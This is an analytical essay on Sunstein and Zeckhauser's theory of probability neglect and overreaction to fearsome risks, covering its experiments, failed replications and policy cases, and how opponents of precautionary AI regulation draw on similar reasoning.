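# Sunstein and Zeckhauser on Overreaction to Fearsome Risks, and the Dispute over AI Regulation

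## What Sunstein and Zeckhauser argued, 2000 to 2011

In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser argue that people and governments overreact to frightening but improbable dangers. When a harm is easy to picture, people focus on how terrible it would be and hardly consider how likely it is, so they pay for protection that does little good. Sunstein is a legal scholar who works on regulation, and Zeckhauser is a professor of political economy at Harvard. Their article was published in *Environmental and Resource Economics*, and its examples come mostly from pollution, nuclear power and terrorism. It does not discuss artificial intelligence, but opponents of precautionary AI regulation have since used its concepts.

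The article uses "fearsome risk" to mean one that stirs strong emotion, such as fear or anxiety. The outcome is usually grave and the probability usually low. The standard for a sensible reaction is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Sunstein (2002) gives an example in *Probability Neglect*. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $900 has an expected cost of 90 cents, though a very cautious person might still pay $100 to eliminate it. But if the same person would also pay $100 to eliminate a one-in-100,000 chance of that loss, which has an expected cost of less than a cent, they are wrongly ignoring a hundredfold difference in probability.

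### Two earlier ideas

The article joins two lines of work, one of which began with Patt and Zeckhauser's *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (2000). Action bias is a tendency to act even when acting is not worthwhile. Patt and Zeckhauser thought that people generally have good reasons to like action, and that the bias arises when they carry the habit into situations where those reasons do not apply. They surveyed people about hypothetical environmental decisions in which a decision maker could help one of two sites. Respondents chose to improve one site over keeping the other from getting worse, even though which site counted as improved and which as preserved depended on arbitrary wording.

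None of that concerned fear. If anything, the preference works against precaution, since precaution means keeping things from getting worse. Zeckhauser carried into the later article the general point that people like to make a difference, and that they like it more when they get credit for it.

Sunstein developed the other line of argument in a 2002 essay, written in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when Americans were giving up air travel and buying gas masks. He used the name "probability neglect" for the pattern of reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. Large differences in probability often do change behavior, he wrote, but much less than standard theory predicts when emotions are strong. He also thought that hope works the same way as fear, and his essay includes a lottery player who, facing odds of one in 76 million, says, "It's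 just a number. I'll win."

Probability neglect is easy to confuse with availability, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. Availability means judging an event more likely because examples of it come easily to mind. For example, someone who has just watched footage of a plane crash may wrongly believe that crashes are common. Someone who refuses to fly despite knowing that crashes are extremely rare may instead be neglecting the probability. Sunstein admitted that the two are hard to separate in practice. If officials publish the probability and people stay just as afraid, availability is the less likely explanation.

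Sunstein applied the idea to terrorism in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003). In a working paper, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2008) argued that neglecting probabilities is likely to lead to action bias.

### From a vivid picture to a law

Sunstein and Zeckhauser began with individual psychology, arguing that a vivid outcome stirs emotion, which crowds out the thought that the outcome is improbable. In the January 2009 draft of the article, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) put this as a metaphor: "emotional activity dampens cognitive activity." The published version adds a neurological account, in which activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, impairs the regions that do deliberate reasoning. Sunstein and Zeckhauser borrowed this explanation; their own experiments asked law students about money, cancer risks and electric shocks, and did not examine brain activity.

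During the sniper attacks around Washington, DC, in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy gas in Virginia. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think these trips almost certainly raised the drivers' risk of dying, because driving is dangerous. They make a similar point about airport security, which may cause more deaths than it prevents if long lines lead travelers to drive instead of fly.

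Frightened people also want the government to act, and advocates of new laws have learned to reach them by describing tragedies and rarely quoting probabilities. The draft asks the reader to imagine two campaigns against drunk driving, one that gives the odds of a fatal crash as one in a million and one that shows a car wrapped around a tree and a grieving family beside it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser predict that the second would be more effective. Environmental groups reasoned similarly in a long dispute over American environmental impact statements. They wanted agencies to discuss the worst case in these documents, partly because the public remembers a worst case even when it is unlikely. The government at first required this, then changed its rule so that agencies had to consider unlikely events only if they were not entirely remote and speculative. The Supreme Court upheld the change in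 1989, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser find it reasonable, at least at first glance.

Officials then supply what the public demands. They may share the public's bias, or they may expect credit for acting or blame for failing to act. Sunstein and Zeckhauser illustrate blame with the limit on arsenic in drinking water. Three days before leaving office, the Clinton administration moved to tighten the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the new limit, then reversed itself after a public outcry.

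Costs should restrain demands for protection from environmental hazards, but often they do not, because the people making the demands usually don't pay for the protection. A family living beside a waste dump lives with the fear but pays almost none of the cleanup bill, so it has no reason to worry if the cleanup costs far more than the benefit it brings. Averages can also hide how much some households pay. One estimate that Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite put the yearly cost of the arsenic limit at 86 cents per household in water districts with more than a million households, and at $163 in districts with between 101 and 500. A regulator who weighed costs against benefits would have set a stricter limit for big districts than for small ones.

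### Four sources of overreaction

Probability neglect is only one of the ways in which a society can overreact to an environmental risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein list four:

1. Someone else usually imposes the risk, and indignation at that stirs a reaction larger than the danger warrants. The split between those who demand action and those who pay makes this worse.
2. People misperceive the risk, believing it to be larger than it is.
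3. Analysts calculate the risk but make a cautious assumption at each step, so that the final estimate lies far above the best one.
4. The estimate is accurate, and emotion leads people to disregard it.

Cautious assumptions compound when a risk estimate is the product of several factors. If an analyst triples each of four factors to be safe, the estimate comes out 81 times too high. Patt and Zeckhauser had already warned in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment* that such margins can inflate an estimate by orders of magnitude. The inflation is worst for risks that take the most steps to calculate, so society ends up guarding most heavily against complicated risks that may be smaller than familiar ones.

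The article is about the last item on the list, neglect of a probability that somebody has already estimated accurately. That is a narrower claim than the title suggests. It also takes accurate estimates for granted, though Zeckhauser and Sunstein's own account of environmental science shows how hard they are to make. Most environmental harms build up slowly and affect many people slightly, and researchers cannot ethically test them on human beings. So they feed large doses to mice and extrapolate, first to small doses and then to people. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that one researcher may judge a risk to be one in a million while another judges it a hundred times as high. In a footnote, they mention the philosopher Jon Elster, who had explored whether planning for the worst case might be right where nobody can assess the probabilities. They reply that committed Bayesians would assign subjective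 probabilities anyway, but don't pursue the question.

### Three Mile Island and the other cases

Their main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, found that the public had received very small doses of radiation. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011), a magazine account of the published article, quotes its conclusion that there would be "no detectable additional cases of cancer." Zeckhauser and Sunstein put the expected number of additional cases at less than one. Yet the accident, they write, turned opinion so strongly against nuclear power that it ended the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. Utilities built coal and oil plants instead, and the air pollution from those plants surely did far more damage to health than the accident had.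 *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly averted nuclear catastrophe, had opened the same month and added to the public reaction.

The comparison between the accident and the coal smoke is strong, though some of that coal would have burned anyway. Orders for new reactors had been falling for several years before the accident as costs rose, and utilities went on to finish many reactors that were already under construction. It is also unclear whether the case illustrates probability neglect. The film made disaster easy to imagine, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser themselves cite Three Mile Island as an instance of people misperceiving a risk. If the public believed that reactors were likely to kill them, it had misjudged the probability rather than neglected it.

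Love Canal fits the theory better. Residents of this neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, discovered that they were living beside an abandoned chemical dump. The local health department published controlled studies that found little evidence of harm, but these calmed no one. One mother of three sick children looked at the figures and began to cry, asking whether she was going to die. The alarm contributed to the federal Superfund legislation on abandoned waste sites. According to Zeckhauser and Sunstein, Congress passed it without careful attention to how likely the health benefits were. Reason magazine cited a study from about a decade earlier, by James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi, which found that at most Superfund sites the average cost of avoiding one cancer case was above $100 million. The Environmental Protection Agency's new figure in 2011 for the value of preventing one expected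 death was about $9 million. The spending was out of proportion to the risk, but roughly in line with the sums named by students frightened by a gruesome description of cancer, which scale up to $210 million per case according to a correction the magazine later printed.

The campaign against Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, went much the same way. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cautioned that a child's chance of getting cancer from it was low, but this did little to reduce the public demand for action. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax infected a small number of people. The government spent heavily on protection against further infections, and private institutions told people to take extraordinary care when opening their mail.

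### What government should do

Sunstein and Zeckhauser's main remedy is for agencies to weigh the costs of a regulation against its benefits, using the best estimates of the relevant probabilities, and for a central office to check their work. In the United States that office is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. The Obama administration chose Sunstein to run it when the draft was nearly finished, and he held the post when the article was published. Reason magazine joked about the appointment and doubted that he would succeed. There are some grounds for that doubt in the article itself, where Sunstein and Zeckhauser say that officials are prone to the same neglect of probability as everyone else.

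The best answer to it is in the 2002 essay. An agency has to estimate how likely a harm is before it can put a number on the benefit of preventing it, so requiring numbers makes probability hard to neglect, whatever officials feel. Sunstein points to a 1991 case in which a federal court struck down an EPA ban on asbestos products. By the agency's own figures, the ban on asbestos pipe would have saved three lives over thirteen years, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The same requirement can also prompt protection against dangers the public has overlooked.

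Zeckhauser and Sunstein also recommend information and education, which is odd given what they report about Love Canal. They cite research in which people grew more worried after discussing a very unlikely risk, even when most of what they heard was credible reassurance. Sunstein had earlier suggested that a government trying to calm people may do better to change the subject.

Where fear persists, Sunstein and Zeckhauser want government to look for the cheapest way to reduce it, "almost in the spirit of looking for a placebo." Their example is mounted police at night, who may catch fewer criminals than squad cars do but reassure people with the sound of hooves. Such a measure should be visible and cheap, and people should believe it works. They defend these measures on the ground that fear is a real harm, both because it is unpleasant and because it leads to wasteful precautions. They add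 that relieving fear does not override every other concern, and that some measures backfire. A police officer posted at the door of every college building, for example, might remind students of shootings all day.

### The authors' qualifications

Sunstein and Zeckhauser thought that people make the mistake of underreacting to risks as well as overreacting. They write that panic and passivity are opposite ends of a spectrum, and that most of the literature had dealt with passivity. When no example of a danger comes to mind, people give it too little weight. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, published in The New Republic, Sunstein blames inaction partly on unrealistic optimism, such as most drivers' belief that they are better than average.

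Emotion can also produce underreaction. A person who ignores probability will undervalue a measure that makes a likely disaster less likely. In a short companion chapter, *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) illustrate this attitude with the remark "I'm sure it's going to happen anyway." The theory therefore predicts excessive precaution only when the probability is actually low.

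Sunstein and Zeckhauser are also careful about individual cases. They say it is hard to call the anthrax precautions excessive, because hindsight may mislead and the country may simply have been lucky that there was no larger plot. Their evidence is the pattern across dozens of cases. This is a fair reply to the charge of hindsight, but it depends on how the cases are chosen. They chose theirs as illustrations and did not sample frightening risks to count how often the response was too large or too small.

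Sunstein and Zeckhauser say in a footnote to their discussion of Love Canal, Alar and similar episodes that they reach no final conclusion about what the government should have done in any of them. But they call the response to Three Mile Island an overreaction without that reservation. They also describe the Iraq War as arguably the most severe recent overreaction, while granting that a full explanation of the war would have to include much else.

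## The experiments behind probability neglect and their later tests

Sunstein and Zeckhauser chose their policy cases as illustrations, so the claim that frightened people neglect probability has to rest on experiments. Sunstein considered the clearest to be one from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" and to name the most they would pay to avoid the shock. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. The median payment to avoid the $20 loss rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

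Dividing a payment by the probability of an outcome gives the value the payer implicitly places on avoiding it. Someone who pays $10 to avoid an almost certain shock values avoiding it at about $10, while someone who pays $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock values avoiding it at $700. For the $20 loss, the same calculation gives about $18 when the loss is almost certain and $100 when the chance is 1%. So people also overpaid to avoid a small chance of losing money, but by much less.

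Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that emotional outcomes exaggerate a pattern described by prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. On that account, people give too much weight to the step from impossible to barely possible and the step from almost certain to certain, and too little to the differences in between. Rottenstreich and Hsee did not conclude that people ignore probability, and their results fit an exaggerated version of this pattern better than complete neglect. According to a footnote in Zeckhauser and Sunstein's draft, the median payment to avoid a certain shock was $19.86. Going from a 1% chance to a 99% chance therefore added $3 to the price, and the last percentage point added almost $10.

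A 1% chance is also far larger than the risks environmental regulators usually deal with. The evidence on these smaller risks comes from a study of arsenic.

### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein first ran this study with 83 law students at the University of Chicago, for his 2002 essay. He and Zeckhauser repeated it at Harvard Law School in 2008 with 67 students. They asked each student for the most he or she would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in 100,000 or one in 1,000,000. Some students read only that the disease was cancer, and others also read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. That made four groups, of 13 to 20 students each at Harvard. The students ticked one of seven amounts: $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more.

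| School | Description | Risk | Median payment | Mean payment | Median payment divided by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $194.44 | $10 million |
| Chicago | Plain | 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 | $71.25 | $25 million |
| Chicago | Vivid | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $241.30 | $10 million |
| Chicago | Vivid | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 | $132.95 | $100 million |
| Harvard | Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $241.25 | $10 million |
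| Harvard | Plain | 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 | $59.21 | $25 million |
| Harvard | Vivid | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $250.00 | $10 million |
| Harvard | Vivid | 1 in 1,000,000 | $200 | $211.67 | $200 million |

The last column is the implied price of avoiding one case of cancer. If 100,000 people each face a risk of one in 100,000 and each pay $100, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected case. If people cared about probability in the way standard theory assumes, the figure would be about the same for both risks. With the plain description, it was two and a half times as high for the smaller risk. With the vivid description at Harvard, it was 20 times as high. (Reason magazine's corrected figure of $210 million matches the mean payment in that last group.)

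The vivid description raised the amount students would pay to avoid the smaller risk but hardly changed the amount for the larger one. This helps answer an objection that Zeckhauser and Sunstein raise themselves, that some students may have learned from the description that these deaths were especially horrible. If students were paying more because the deaths seemed worse, payments for both risks should have gone up.

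The statistical evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. At Harvard, the difference between the two risks was highly significant with the plain description and far from significant with the vivid one. One sentence in Zeckhauser and Sunstein's draft reverses this, attributing the significant result to the "emotional" description. The word should be "unemotional," as their table and next paragraph show, and their companion chapter reports the result correctly. However, the chapter misstates one of the Chicago medians for the vivid description as $200, when the original essay has $100.

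The most important test is whether the gap in payments between the two risks was smaller with the vivid description. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write that it was and that the result was highly significant, but they give no figure for this test. At Chicago, the result was not significant. Making the risk ten times as large raised the mean payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one, a difference Sunstein called "highly suggestive." He and Zeckhauser later described the Chicago sample as too small for firm conclusions, although the Harvard sample was smaller.

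With 13 students in one vivid group and 15 in the other, the Harvard study would probably have missed an increase of 81% like the one at Chicago. A tenfold increase would have been much harder to miss. The lack of a significant difference is therefore good evidence that the students did not respond in proportion to the risk, but much weaker evidence that they did not respond at all.

Sunstein warned that the medians should be treated with caution because the list of amounts offered only $50 and $100 between $25 and $200. $100 was also the middle of the seven options, so a student with no idea what to pay might have ticked it. The questions were about eliminating a risk, and people pay extra to bring a risk down to zero. The study therefore doesn't test how people respond to reducing a risk without eliminating it, although Zeckhauser and Sunstein introduce it as evidence about both.

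People are also bad at telling small probabilities apart even when nothing frightens them. Sunstein's essay describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. This may be partly because each risk seems "small" when seen alone, but the problem persists when people see the risks side by side. In one survey, people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of serious injury by three times as much. With the plain description of arsenic, too, payments differed only about fourfold for a tenfold difference in risk, though Zeckhauser and Sunstein suspect that the word "cancer" may have been frightening enough to cause some of this insensitivity.

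### Shocks for pay, and nuclear waste

In a second experiment, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked students in the same Harvard class how much money they would need to accept a painful but harmless electric shock. The shock was either certain or had a 1% chance of happening, and it would come either right after class or after a class one year later. If a student asked for less than the experimenters were prepared to pay, the experiment would go ahead at the experimenters' price, so students had no reason to exaggerate.

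For a shock that day, the median price was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. For a shock in a year, it was $100 if certain and $50 at 1%. Neither difference was close to statistically significant. A price of $50 for a 1% chance works out to $5,000 per expected shock, a hundred times the $50 for a certain shock that day.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein had also expected that a year of waiting would make people anxious and so raise the price, but the price did not rise, and they rejected the hypothesis. They suggest that the mere thought of a shock may be upsetting enough that neither the delay nor the probability adds much, or that people may find it hard to imagine how bad the later anxiety would be. Their third hypothesis was that the extra anxiety would make people neglect probability even more, but it depended on the second, which had failed.

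The means were far higher than the medians because a few students named enormous sums. For a shock that day, the mean was $1,283 if the shock was certain and $661 if its probability was 1%. Zeckhauser and Sunstein sensibly compared ranks instead of means, but the groups facing a certain shock had only 12 and 14 students. The data are hard to reconcile with a hundredfold difference in price, but a twofold difference could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also had no version with an unemotional outcome, such as losing money, so it cannot show that emotion was why the students gave probability so little weight.

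Emotions other than fear, such as outrage, may have a similar effect. Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998), whom both Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite, compared radiation from nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements. People found nuclear waste just as threatening when the risk was one in a million as when it was one in 100,000, but for radon the difference in risk mattered. When the risks were identical, people felt more threatened by the waste and were more inclined to act. Outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced the effect, but only to that of a 2,000-fold difference.

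Those multiples are less impressive than they seem, because if people barely respond to probability, even a modest effect of outrage will match the effect of a huge difference in risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention another explanation, that people want compensation for being wronged, in an amount that has little to do with how likely the harm is. In that case, the reaction might not be a mistake about risk.

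### A failed replication

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) includes the best-known attempt to repeat Rottenstreich and Hsee's work. It retested 28 findings from psychology with 15,305 participants in total. From the 2001 article, it repeated the first study, in which people chose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50, rather than the one involving electric shocks. In the original study of 40 people, 70% preferred the kiss when the chance of getting the prize was 1%, and 35% preferred it when the prize was certain.

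In the replication, with 7,218 people, 47% chose the kiss when the chance of getting it was 1%, and 51% chose it when it was certain. This small difference was in the opposite direction from the original, with an effect size of -0.08 compared with 0.74. An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small. FORRT's entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, in an online atlas of replications, classifies the replication as a failure and lists no other attempt to repeat any of the article's experiments.

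This counts against the general theory, because Sunstein applied it to hope as well as fear. It doesn't test the shock result, because people in the kiss study chose between two pleasant prizes, while people in the shock study put a price on avoiding something painful. But both results came from the same article, so the shock study would be worth repeating on the same scale.

### Side effects and odors

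Experiments on the side effects of medicines provide better evidence about unpleasant outcomes. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, first asked 82 students at the University of Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects. The students then chose between pairs of equally effective medicines, and between pairs of gambles that replaced the side effects with the amounts of money they had named.

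Suppose a student would pay 15 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 20 to avoid diarrhea. One medicine has a 15% chance of causing fever, and the other has a 10% chance of causing diarrhea. The expected loss is 2.25 francs for the first and 2 francs for the second, so the second is slightly better. But a student who ignores the probabilities and follows maximin, which Suter and colleagues call minimax, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That student will take the first medicine, and would do so even if the fever were certain.

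The odds of choosing the option with the better expected value were about twice as high for money as for medicines. Students made the same choice in both versions of a problem only 55% of the time, little better than chance. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz had found a sharper contrast in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014). About three quarters of participants followed expected value when choosing between monetary gambles, and about three quarters used maximin when choosing between medicines.

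People who seem to ignore probability might still be using it in a very distorted way. In the version of prospect theory that Suter and colleagues tested, a probability p gets the weight

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Here γ measures how sensitive a person is to differences in probability, and δ raises or lowers all the weights. When both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ falls to 0.3 while δ stays at 1, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.2 and a 99% chance a weight of about 0.8, so a 99-fold difference shrinks to a fourfold one. As γ approaches zero, all probabilities except 0 and 1 get the same weight, which amounts to neglect. Suter and colleagues therefore included very small and very large probabilities, where prospect theory predicts that people will be most sensitive to differences and maximin predicts no sensitivity. Prospect theory best described most students'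 choices between gambles, but maximin was the better description for many more students when they chose between medicines than when they chose between gambles.

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov suggested in 2010 that these gaps might come from arithmetic instead of emotion, since people can easily multiply $20 by a percentage but not a shock. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half of the students the price they had named beside each side effect, which made no difference. *Feeling the numbers* (2014) also reports that people are less sensitive to probability for a $100 voucher toward a romantic dinner than for one toward an electricity bill, even though both prizes have a value in dollars. In *Money does not stink*, people gambling with unpleasant odors were less sensitive to probability than people gambling with equivalent amounts of money.

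Emotion may not explain the whole gap. The Basel students rated the side effects only slightly more upsetting than the matching sums, at 6.3 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale. The method also assumes that the prices students named capture how bad each side effect is. The median student would pay 100 francs to avoid a week of memory loss and 12.50 to avoid a week of fatigue. If students on a budget understate how much worse memory loss is, choosing the medicine that risks fatigue may be sensible even when a calculation based on their prices favors the other one.

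It is also unclear how emotion would produce neglect. Zeckhauser and Sunstein's metaphor of emotion dampening thought suggests that frightened people lack the mental capacity to handle probabilities. Philips, Pachur and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 153 students in Belgium in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* If a shortage of mental capacity caused the affect gap, hurrying people should have widened it. Time pressure did not widen the gap, and on some measures it narrowed the gap slightly. This is only an indirect test, but it counts against the idea that emotion causes neglect by using up people's capacity to think.

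### From students to governments

Most of the people in these experiments were students answering for themselves. They did not make rules for anyone else, could not win credit or avoid blame by acting, and did not see what a regulation would cost other people. The experiments therefore do not test Sunstein and Zeckhauser's claims about action bias in governments or the neglect of costs. Those claims still depend mainly on the policy cases.

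No money changed hands in most of the experiments, and people may pay more attention to probability when the costs are real. Sunstein points to a study in which frequent travelers were willing to give up less money and time to reduce a small risk of an airplane disaster, presumably because they would have to give them up more often. He also notes that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious harm. Insensitivity to small probabilities can even lead people to take too few precautions. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt.

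The experimenters usually gave people one exact probability, which they could accept as correct, but in public disputes people often hear several. When Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting information from government and industry about a risk, they treated the more alarming account as more informative, whichever side it came from. This may well be a bias, but it involves misjudging the probability rather than neglecting it.

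No published experiment seems to have varied both the stated probability of an AI catastrophe and how vividly it is described. The nearest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided discussion about whether advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. The median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Afterward, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend, so its opinions are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. People who put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% or more are also not neglecting a low probability, although their estimate may be wrong.

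## The argument in disputes over AI regulation, 2019 to 2026

Opponents of precautionary AI regulation (rules that burden an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm) reason much as Sunstein and Zeckhauser did, but they seem to have taken little from the 2011 article. Ronald Bailey covered the article for Reason that year but did not mention AI. In later writing on AI, Adam Thierer and Gregory Dickinson cite Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005) instead, and Kevin Frazier makes a similar case without mentioning Sunstein.

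Bailey was already more hostile to regulation than Sunstein and Zeckhauser, who trusted agencies to weigh costs against benefits. He quoted H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with "an endless series of hobgoblins, all of them imaginary," and added that a one-in-a-million risk is close to imaginary. He calculated that avoiding such a risk is worth about $9 at the government's own valuation of a life. This calculation depends on knowing that the risk is one in a million. Critics of AI regulation have usually called AI's dangers "speculative," but a speculative danger is not necessarily improbable.

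In 2019, Daniel Castro, vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said that some AI policies were "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios." He and Michael McLaughlin criticized the precautionary principle, under which whoever proposes a risky technology has to prove it safe. They listed ten drawbacks, including slower development, higher prices and a weaker position against China.

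Thierer takes his account of the precautionary principle from Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, he argues that the principle's worst effects are invisible. If the law forbids trial and error, engineers can't learn from their mistakes, and the public never finds out what it missed. He would permit new technology by default and rely on lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law when something goes wrong. But he allows strict precaution for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb." Read literally, the "or" means that a catastrophic harm qualifies even if it is improbable. Thierer is surely right that the vast majority of AI is nothing like a ticking bomb, but the disputed bills are mostly about the few most advanced models.

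Hawaii's legislature later considered a bill that adopted the precautionary principle by name and called for regulating anything that might seriously endanger people or nature, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative." A new state office would have decided when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* describes this as a demand for proof that a product will never harm anyone. That exaggerates the bill, but its actual wording is still bad, because the office could hold back a good diagnostic tool on a guess and nobody would count the patients who went without it.

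### Frazier on action bias

Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, wrote *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* after Congress declined to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025. State legislators had hundreds of AI bills pending, on subjects from election deepfakes to catastrophic harm. Frazier blames the rush on action bias, "our predisposition to do something rather than nothing." He uses the term much as Patt and Zeckhauser do, but leaves out their point that officials act because they get credit for it. In his account, legislators act simply because they dislike a gap in the law.

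He doubts they can fill it well. Developers do not fully understand their own models, users are still finding out what AI is good for, and nobody can predict how a rule will affect the technology. Bad laws also tend to stay in force. Truck drivers must set out warning triangles when they park, which a driverless truck can't do. When the federal government required labels on food containing sesame, many producers added sesame to more foods to avoid breaking the rule.

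The two examples show that lawmakers are bad at foreseeing consequences, which is a reason for care with any law, including one that limits regulation. They don't show action bias, because the triangle rule made sense when every truck had a driver, and sesame does endanger people who are allergic to it.

The cases in *Beware of panic policies* (2025) are closer to Sunstein and Zeckhauser's. In November 2001, the American Academy of Pediatrics proposed that every infant on a plane have its own seat. Parents who had to buy the extra ticket might have driven instead, which is much more dangerous. A group of pediatricians calculated that even if nobody switched to driving and the seat cost only $20 per round trip, the rule would cost about $4.3 million per year of life saved, with future years discounted. The Federal Aviation Administration rejected the proposal, so the example also shows a regulator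 resisting public alarm with the kind of analysis Sunstein and Zeckhauser recommend.

Frazier applies the lesson to proposals to ban some AI tools for young people. He accepts that AI use has ended in tragedy for several young Americans, but he warns that bans could take support away from children who can't get a psychiatrist. Any sponsor of a ban ought to answer that concern. But Frazier doesn't estimate how many children the tools help or harm, so he hasn't shown that the bans would be an overreaction.

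He does not oppose all regulation. In *The End of the AI Binary* (2026), he calls the collapse of the split between "accelerationists" and "doomers" overdue, and he proposes remedies that a supporter of AI regulation could accept.

The most ambitious proposal is to build randomized experiments into the law. Some AI companies would follow one set of testing and reporting steps, others would follow a second set, and the legislature would then adopt whichever worked better. This could determine which reporting format produces more useful information, but not which rules prevent a rare disaster, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models and the disaster might not happen under either set of rules.

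A sunrise clause delays enforcement until the government is ready, for example until the agency has staff and money and has consulted the companies. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier points to California's privacy agency, which fell so far behind in writing its rules that a court postponed them. But opponents could use a sunrise clause to keep a law from ever taking effect by refusing to fund the agency.

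A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date, perhaps after two years, unless legislators renew it. Frazier admits that these clauses often disappoint, because sponsors promise a review to win votes and then renew the law without a serious one, and because companies can't tell how much to spend on complying with a law that may lapse. He suggests writing the criteria for renewal into the law and having university law centers do the evaluation. Of his three remedies, the sunset clause best suits a danger of unknown size, since a review can lead legislators to tighten the law or let it expire.

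### Dickinson's defense of doing less

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, wants lawmakers in most cases to stop writing laws for particular technologies. His *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) repeatedly cites *Laws of Fear* but not the 2011 article. It also quotes Sunstein's 2002 essay on probability neglect for the claim that elected officials "ordinarily face strong incentives to respond to excessive fear." His footnotes mention Love Canal and Alar, drawing on *Laws of Fear*.

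His evidence is mostly historical. The Catholic Church first praised the printing press as a "divine art" and later banned books. A Brooklyn newspaper warned in 1899 that magazines were spreading "brain-rot." In 1954, the Senate held hearings on comic books and juvenile delinquency, and publishers censored themselves to avoid a law. A New York department store installed a passenger elevator in 1857 and removed it when customers were too frightened to get in. States later passed detailed elevator laws, some of them silly. Minnesota, for example, required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

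The fears about novels and comics concerned morals, so they are a poor guide to a technology that might physically hurt people. Elevators are a better comparison, but they don't clearly support Dickinson. He acknowledges that early elevators often failed catastrophically, and some of the statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. He does not show that elevators would have become as safe without those requirements. His list also consists of technologies whose critics look foolish now, and leaves out ones like asbestos and cigarettes, whose critics were right.

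Dickinson would rely on existing general law rather than new statutes. ChatGPT once falsely said that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Under defamation law, courts can already hold a company liable for such a statement if the company designed the system carelessly or kept publishing the falsehood after learning of it. If a self-driving car crashes and nobody can find out what went wrong, a court could presume negligence from the nature of the accident, or hold the maker liable without proof of fault.

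This is persuasive for harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay, but much less so for a disaster whose damages would far exceed the responsible company's assets. The threat of a lawsuit is then too small to make the company careful enough. Dickinson wants legal responses to come "after the harm, not before the idea," which is too late for some harms.

Dickinson also accepts Sunstein's account of overreaction but rejects most of his remedy. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that no central body can gather the knowledge needed to weigh a law's costs against its benefits. He says no one knows whether the gains from new laws on data privacy and manipulative web design outweigh the loss of the inventions they prevent. But if no one can know that, it is hard to see how he can know that legislators are overreacting, since calling a response excessive requires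 some idea of how large it should be.

### Is the danger vivid and improbable?

The case against precautionary AI rules has four premises: the danger is vivid, its probability is low, officials gain by acting, and they ignore the costs of acting.

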